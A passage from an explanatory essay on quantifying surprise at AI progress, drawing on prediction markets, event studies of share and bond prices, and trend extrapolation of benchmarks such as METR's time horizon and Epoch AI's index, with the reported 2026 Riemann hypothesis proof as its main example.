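In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size, and the conjecture became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times.

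Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2035 just before the proof was announced, down from the 2040s in July. The proof therefore came about nine years earlier than the latest forecast and at least 14 years earlier than the July forecast.

As with Navier–Stokes, assuming a constant chance of success over time gives a rough surprisal. A median nine years away implies a chance of about 0.9% for the 41 days left in 2026, or 6.9 bits. A July forecast with a median of 2045 implies about 1.6% for the rest of the year, or 5.9 bits. The nine-year forecast gets the higher surprisal, despite giving twice the chance per month, because much less of the year was left. Comparing forecasts with different windows requires first converting them to the same length of time.

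These figures probably overstate the surprise, because many people enter a forecast on Metaculus and never update it. Mowshowitz thought the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Suppose ten forecasters gave a proof in 2026 a 1% chance in the spring, and only four of them returned in October and raised their estimates to 10%. The median would still be 1%, a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but the surprisal for the four who updated would be 3.3 bits. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

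In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeta function's zeros obey it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to being solved. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. On 6 October it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a step toward the full hypothesis.

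However, even people with recent information did not expect the proof. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician who knew about the October result, told the Hindustan Times that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". About five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for a proof. Understanding AI, another newsletter, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve an additional Millennium problem by the end of the year. The word "additional" suggests that they answered after Navier–Stokes, so this is probably the most up-to-date of the recorded forecasts. A 10% chance corresponds to a surprisal of 3.3 bits, and the figure for Riemann alone must be higher, because four other problems were also unsolved. If Riemann accounted for half of the 10%, its surprisal was 4.3 bits. Claude, asked about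 a 40-day window, had given a probability of 0.05%.

A few people did bet on an early proof. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that there would be one by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won $200. The even odds show only that Schwartz thought the chance was at least 50% and Litt thought it was at most 50%. Mowshowitz thought Litt could easily have hedged by betting the other way elsewhere at much longer odds.

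Manifold had a contract on the proof, but its price is very hard to interpret. In two snapshots of Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders put "human-AI collaboration" at 20% and 8%, and "no proof" at 75% and 86%. No more than 20 people had traded. The contract requires publication in a prestigious journal, so a correct proof in 2026 could still miss the deadline. If nobody proves the hypothesis in time, Manifold cancels the market and refunds everyone, so a bet on "no proof" can lose money but can never win any. Under these terms, "no proof" should have cost nothing, and the other prices should have reflected only who would find a proof if there was one. Traders evidently bet as if "no proof" could pay out.

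In another Manifold market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, the creator ruled that an AI reciting a human's published proof from memory would have counted. A third, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, stood at 3% in April 2026. It named the wrong company, so its price gives only a lower limit on the chance traders saw of a proof by anyone.

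Broader questions received higher probabilities. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers many problems, and Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* allows many more years. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, posed on Metaculus by isinlor (2020), has no early deadline and concerns only who or what will solve the next problem. The last row of the table, from Manifold's *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?*, concerns the hypothesis itself (ZFC is the usual set of axioms for mathematics).

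| Event | Forecast | Probability | Surprisal if it happens (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone solves an additional Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% | 3.3 |
| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | Manifold, April 2026 | 29% | 1.8 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus, November 2025 | 38% | 1.4 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 | Manifold, February 2026 | 50% | 1.0 |
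| The Riemann hypothesis is true and provable | Manifold, October 2025 | 89% | 0.2 |

People can make the proof look more or less surprising by quoting a narrower or broader question. The Navier–Stokes result had already fulfilled the third and fourth descriptions in September, so the Riemann proof could not add to the surprise on those two.

The table also separates surprise at the date of the proof from surprise at the result. Most mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis was true, and Understanding AI reports that the conclusion did not surprise them but the timing surprised many people. By Manifold's figures, learning that the hypothesis is true carried 0.2 bits of surprise, while a disproof, which had a 7% probability, would have carried 3.8. Nearly all the surprise therefore came from when the proof arrived and how Alpöge found it.

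Mowshowitz's reaction combined high surprisal with little change of belief. He found the timing surprising, but wrote that he "mostly did not update" on the news, because earlier advances in mathematics had already caused most of the change in his views. Others saw the proof as a warning sign about AI in general and reacted more strongly.

### How far beliefs should move

In December 2024 Yudkowsky advised people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that since they could predict the news would come one day, they should have that reaction now. The same rule, that well-formed beliefs should not drift predictably, applied to the survey dates. A trader's current probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next week, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

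Beliefs that follow this rule on average can still drift in quiet periods. Suppose a contract on a proof before some deadline costs 10 cents, and a proof next week, which has a 1 in 50 chance, would raise the price to a dollar. If no proof appears that week, the price should fall to about 8.2 cents, because the likely small loss has to balance the unlikely large gain. Mowshowitz made this correction to Yudkowsky's advice at the time, saying that people should feel the shock now and then undo a little of it whenever the expected date moves later.

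Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a test. They measure the uncertainty of a belief as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, uncertainty ends at zero, so:

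expected total movement = p₀(1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the first probability. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Since q should equal p on average, this difference should average zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with a bet that two coin tosses will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

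A contract on another Millennium problem, P versus NP, moved much more than this sum would suggest. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the Riemann proof, the software writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that real-money markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. The square of a move from 5% to 50% is 0.20, so the contract moved about four times as much in one week as expected over its whole life from a 5% start (0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05). At 50%, the expected movement before it settles is another 0.25. Measured as Bayesian surprise, the traders' beliefs changed by 1.2 bits, compared with the 0.08 bits that Christiano anticipated for his view of transformative AI after an Olympiad medal.

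A single price path is weak evidence of overreaction, even when it looks like this one. Suppose perfectly rational traders price a contract at 5% and know there is a 10% chance of a major breakthrough in a related problem. The price will rise to 50% if the breakthrough happens and fall to zero if it doesn't. The average is still 5%, which is also the chance that the contract eventually pays out. One in ten such contracts will make exactly this jump, and the small movements of the other nine keep average movement at 0.05. McKenzie reported this contract because it had jumped, so an analyst can't treat it as a random draw.

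Augenblick and Rabin give a cutoff for judging a single path. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. For a contract that starts at 50%, this gives a cutoff of 5, which they reduce to 2.69 with a finer argument. For one that starts at 5%, the simple cutoff is 0.95, far above the P versus NP contract's movement of 0.20. Pooling many contracts makes the test stronger, but Augenblick and Rabin advise using the pooled test only if total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 jumps of 0.20.

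Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, but also that 5% had been too low. If he is right, part of the jump corrected an earlier mistake and was not a response to the proof. He also thought the market's 16% for a verified answer within 37 days was too high, and its prices for 2029 and later too low. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics, but it is unclear how strong it is as evidence about P versus NP, so this finding doesn't settle whether the market overreacted.

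Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, whose sports markets attract a lot of money, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

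A heavily traded sports market is a poor model for a contract on mathematics. In February, the price of Kalshi's Millennium contract went from 20 cents to 12, then to 40, then to 16. That is a movement of at least 0.14 if each change counts as one step, while uncertainty fell by only 0.03. A few small orders could explain the difference.

The test also fails for forecast dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be likely under some rational process if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Probabilities avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. A run of medians like 2059, the 2040s and 2035 is therefore not enough to show that forecasters adjusted too slowly. Metaculus did show December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2025, but that question had only 21 forecasters. Testing date forecasts would require the forecasters'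 full distributions at each point.

### LK-99 and the price of excitement

In July 2023 researchers in South Korea reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known material has this property, and discovering one would have been very valuable. Prices for a successful replication reached the 40s or 50s on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, then fell to 5 to 10 cents as laboratories failed to reproduce the result.

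Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that the markets were foolish to follow media excitement instead of expert opinion. Its author reports that the best physicists he knew were very sceptical all along. He bet against the material and made a profit, but that is weak evidence, since with "yes" priced at 45 cents, a bet on "no" should win more than half the time. His stronger evidence is that the largest bets on "no" on Manifold came from superforecasters and traders with excellent records, while nobody comparable was among the largest bettors on "yes". He concludes that there was too little informed money to outweigh the bets of people who wanted an exciting story to be true. Real money did not help, since Polymarket and Kalshi reached about the same prices as Manifold.

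Markets can understate surprise as well as overstate it. If LK-99 had worked, its surprisal would have been about 1.2 bits at a market price of 45 cents, but 4.3 bits for a physicist who gave it a 5% chance. The most popular Metaculus question gave a lower probability than the others, apparently because it required the first replication attempt to succeed, while the others accepted any successful replication.

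### Event studies

Few developments in AI have a prediction market of their own, but many affect the prices of shares and bonds. Economists measure such effects with event studies, which compare an asset's return around a piece of news with the return it would probably have had otherwise:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Analysts usually estimate the expected return from how the asset has moved with the whole market in the past. If a share normally rises or falls twice as far as the market, and the market falls 1% on the day, the share's expected return is about −2%.

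The best-known case in AI is Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and investors had become alarmed about R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia's shares lost 17% of their value, about $590 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 1.5%. If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the index, its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return was −14%.

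Subtracting the market's return removes part of the effect being measured. Nvidia made up roughly 6% of the index, so its own fall caused about one percentage point of the index's decline, and other technology shares fell because of the same news. The date of the event is also doubtful. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and nothing new about the model came out on the day of the fall, so the fall marks when investors took notice. The shares regained about 9% on 28 January, so a two-day study would give a much smaller effect than a one-day study.

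Price changes measured over too long a window can miss a large shock. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US government had never applied to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a contract that tracked Anthropic's expected value at its IPO. The implied value fell 14%, from about $550 billion to $475 billion, and was back at $550 billion within a day or two.

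A deeper difficulty is that a price move mixes surprise with value. Before an event, the price already includes the event's effect multiplied by its probability. When the event happens, the price moves by the rest:

price move = (1 − p) × effect on value

If a development raises a company's value by 20% and investors thought it 90% likely, the shares rise by about 2%. They rise by about the same amount if the development raises the company's value by only 2.1% but investors thought it 5% likely. The surprisal is 0.15 bits in the first case and 4.3 bits in the second. An analyst who sees only the price move therefore can't tell how unexpected the development was, because the move also depends on how much the development changed the company's value. For Nvidia, investors did not even agree on whether the effect was positive or negative, since cheaper AI could reduce or increase the demand for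 chips.

Anthropic's share price on the day its model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced is an example of a price move that measures something other than surprise at an AI development. The company had gone public the day before at $83 a share and closed at $97.17. On the day of the announcement the shares fell 8.5%, to $88.91. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Shares Fall 6% Pre-Market After Historic Nasdaq Debut* put them 6% down at 4:19 in the morning, during a worldwide sell-off. Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* reported falls during the day of more than 3% for Nvidia and Meta, 2% for Amazon, 1% for Microsoft and over 6% for the chip company AMD. Taking the average of these, about 3%, as a rough expected fall leaves Anthropic with an abnormal return of −5.5%.

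We can infer almost nothing about the proof from that figure. With one day of trading history, nobody could estimate how Anthropic's shares normally move with the market. Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut* lists other causes, including large funds that had received no shares and an unusual provision that let current and former employees immediately sell about 300 million of theirs. The next trading day, after mathematicians had verified the proof, was no easier to interpret. The S&P 500 was up 4.8% because Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive. According to finanzen.at's *MÄRKTE USA/Wall Street feiert Huang-Rückkehr als Nvidia-CEO* (2026), Anthropic was at $87.55. The article calls this a gain, but it is 1.5% below Friday's close. The proof also had no obvious commercial use, so it may have had little effect on the share price however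 much it surprised investors.

Studying many events at once reduces the noise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because a bond pays a fixed amount. News about AI can change a share price by changing either the company's expected profits or how much investors value future money, but it should change a safe bond's price only through the second.

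Yields, the annual returns on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a ten-year bond with a single payment at the end, a fall of that size raises the price by about 1%. Yields seem to start falling before the release, perhaps because companies give some outside experts early access. Comparing only the day before with the day after would miss part of the fall.

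Many other things move bond yields, and because the releases came about five weeks apart on average, the aftermath of one often overlapped with the next. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate overlapping releases and compared the results with those from other dates in the same years. They also dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for economic news. In these checks, yields still fell substantially around releases that brought good news about AI progress, and the falls often remained statistically significant for longer maturities.

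Andrews and Farboodi identified good news by checking whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around releases after which the date moved earlier. They did not rise around the others, as they should have if those releases had been disappointing. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the "bad" releases were mildly good news on other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

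The fall in yields is puzzling. In standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or fear that AI will kill everyone, so both beliefs should raise yields. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either disaster or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. But yields could also have fallen if investors became more optimistic about growth, because AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or because faster growth may make government debt safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the study gives good evidence that investors reacted to the releases but much weaker evidence of what they came to believe.

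Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates closed models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Yields fell around closed releases, as in Andrews and Farboodi's results, but rose around open ones. An average over both kinds could therefore be close to zero even if every release had changed investors' minds.

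## Departures from the trend

An analyst can measure surprise without asking anyone for a forecast by fitting a curve to past results, extending it, and scoring the gap between the curve and the next result. In the 2022 tournament, this kind of mechanical forecast was competitive with individual participants. It also covers developments that nobody thought to ask about, as long as someone kept records. But the analyst has to choose what to measure, which curve to fit and how far back to go, and each choice can change the result considerably.

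### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its authors updated until 2020, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the old rate:

discontinuity = improvement / past yearly rate − years since the last record

For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year over the decades before 1986. In 1987 a copper-based ceramic raised the record from about 35 kelvin to 93. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin rise would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity was 140 years. The record then rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate a 58-kelvin rise takes about ten years.

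The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth rate had itself been rising (a hyperbolic curve). AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used British warships instead.

A jump can also equal many years of earlier progress because that progress was slow. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years, partly because messages had until then crossed the ocean by ship. A jump in one quantity may not appear in another. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

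AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate. Two AI cases had no jump that large: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to start the current AI boom. The AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier results.

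### How far results normally stray

A discontinuity in years takes no account of how irregular the trend was beforehand. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, correct for this by dividing each forecast error by the error one should expect. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year's cost changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The normalised error is:

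normalised error = (actual − forecast) / (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

Both costs are logarithms. K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the trend. Inside the square root, τ accounts for future shocks, and τ²/m accounts for possible error in the estimated slope.

The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. Suppose that after ten years they cost half of what the trend predicted. The difference in logarithms is 0.69, and the expected error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54, so the normalised error is 1.3. Costs would fall that far below the trend about one time in ten, which is a surprisal of just over three bits.

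Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they fitted the trend to the latest six years of data available at the time, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The simple formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Letting part of each shock carry over into the next year fixed this, and in the solar example it reduced the normalised error to just under 1. Breaks in trend occurred, but they were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so forecasts for a fast-moving field should have wider error bars.

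These results concern costs, and AI benchmarks seldom have such long records. The formula gives an infinite expected squared error when there are only three yearly changes to fit. An analyst can use monthly changes instead, but a few years of monthly data still cover only one short period and perhaps one style of training.

### The scale decides which jump is largest

Benchmark scores pose another problem because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Todd learned from his own forecasts that steady progress multiplies low scores, so a logarithmic scale suits them. Scores near 100% have to flatten even if the systems keep improving. A common remedy is to convert scores to odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The odds double when a score rises from 2% to about 4%, or from 96% to about 98%.

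The best scores on FrontierMath show how much this matters.

| Change in best score | Percentage points | Doublings of the score | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 24%, December 2024 | 22 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 24% to 40.7%, during 2025 | 17 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 40.7% to 94%, by September 2026 | 53 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

In percentage points, the 2026 rise was more than twice as large as the one in December 2024. It was a third as large on the logarithmic scale and about the same size when measured by odds. The size of the discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula also depends on the scale. If the rate during 2025 is taken as the old trend, the 2026 rise was a discontinuity of 2.4 years in percentage points, 0.8 years on the logarithmic scale and 3.3 years by odds.

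None of these scales suits every purpose, and some produce impossible scores. A logarithmic trend through the 2025 scores would reach 117% by the end of 2027. A straight line in percentage points through the same scores, extended backwards, falls below zero in 2023. The odds avoid both problems, but near 100% they depend heavily on a few questions, some of which may have faulty answers.

### METR's time horizon

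METR's time horizon has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to an AI system's success rate against the time tasks take humans. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later figures, notes that the original report had already suggested that doubling may have been faster in 2024, based on only six models.

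METR (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026 after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting others. The table gives the doubling time in days, with METR's 95% intervals where it published them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The new figure for the whole period still uses the old measurements of the earliest models. Since 2023, the trend is about 20% faster on the new tasks. METR made estimates for fewer models on these tasks, but the two sets of models mostly overlap. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are a better set but says they probably measure a slightly different quantity.

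The level of any one model is much less certain than the slope of the trend. Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours in February 2026, twice the figure for the leading model of two months earlier. That is about four and a half months early on the 196-day trend and one month early on the 89-day trend. But METR's interval ran from 5 hours, which would have put the model behind its predecessor, to 66 hours, which would have put it some 20 months ahead of the 196-day trend. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show where its limit lay. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

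*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If this error affects all models equally, it does not change the gap between a new model and the trend, but it matters more for forecasts stated in hours, such as those of the LEAP panel. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

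Measuring discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate can miss large jumps when the trend is this fast. With a doubling every 196 days, the time horizon would have to rise about 400,000-fold at once to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A tenfold jump overnight would astonish most people in the field, but it would count as less than two years of progress.

Performance on real work may also follow a different trend from performance on the test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success in the company's own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, agents in October completed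 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at 50% success, well short of the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model released in February. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which could hide progress.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

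### When the trend itself changes

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

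Noisy data can appear to show a break in a trend where there is none, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process, judging the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

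The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have put the most effort into training, so they are weak evidence that progress sped up in other areas. The index also has no natural unit, so "almost twice as fast" depends on the statistical model used to construct it.

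Whether a result on the faster trend is surprising depends on when the observer accepted that the trend had changed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index in September 2024. On the old trend of 8 points a year, the best score in mid-November 2025 would have been about 146. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since o1-mini, it would have been 153. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which was a year ahead of the old trend and almost exactly on the new one. The second comparison overstates how well the new trend predicts, though, because Epoch AI fitted that trend to data that included such results.

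Someone forecasting in early 2025 had to allow for both the slower and the faster trend. If she thought them equally likely, learning that the faster one had continued would give her one bit of surprisal, and later results close to that trend would add little. An observer who had expected faster progress could be disappointed. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached between two and four hours.

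Official forecasts can be slow to adopt a new trend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used a seven-month doubling time to project that by 2027 AI would complete software tasks of several hours with 80% success. The report came out in February, days after METR published estimates of faster growth. In May, METR measured a task length of 3.1 hours.

The trend may have broken again since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). OpenAI's version shows a smaller change, 16.4 points a year since August 2025 compared with Epoch AI's 14. Outsiders can only partly check the Anthropic figure, because Anthropic redacted most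 of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### ARC-AGI-3 and the conditions of the test

Projecting a trend also means assuming that the test stays the same. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve all the puzzles while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

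In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from under 1% to 70.3%. The 100% score includes almost 30 more points that came from the adapted setup. Without running the March models on an adapted setup too, nobody can say how much of the rise since March would remain. The size of the gap between 70.3% and 100% also depends on the scale: it is only half a doubling on a logarithmic scale, but infinite when measured in odds.

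Even the standard result is hard to express as a number of years ahead of the trend. A benchmark where scores start near zero has no past rate of progress to extrapolate, and dividing by a rate close to zero would make any success look centuries early. Forecasts from March would give a better measure.

Smaller changes in setup can affect scores too. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Chance could explain much of this, since the confidence intervals were wide, but two of the five models METR compared scored significantly better with the old software.

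### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a language model's overall performance is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They measured overall performance by loss, the average surprisal of each next piece of text under the model's predictions. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) increase, so developers can forecast it before training.

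Arithmetic performance improved abruptly rather than smoothly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. A forecaster who had seen only the small models would have had little reason to expect such a large improvement.

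Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 6% to 41% and then 81%. Giving credit for each digit makes the improvement look gradual. They showed that this change of metric smoothed out GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic, and that a harsh enough metric could produce apparent jumps in image models.

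This explains how a smooth process can look abrupt, but users still need the whole answer to be right, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Some jumps also remain even under metrics that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing under these metrics until their loss fell below a threshold. In practice, forecasters can predict such a jump only if someone can identify the threshold in advance.

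Forecasters have a poor record of predicting which capabilities will appear at which level of loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted this, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models were released almost three years apart. Loss measures only the initial training on text, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

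Bengio and colleagues accept that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Their example is again addition. Models improved sharply at it once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a change in how people used the models, so a curve of ability against model size could not have predicted it.

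## Predictions collected before an experiment or rebuilt afterwards

A trend line can't predict the result of a kind of experiment that nobody has run before. Researchers can instead describe the experiment to other people and ask them to predict the result before it becomes public. This is the cleanest way to measure surprise, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time, the experiment settles it, and the written record guards against hindsight bias.

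### Forecasts of social science experiments

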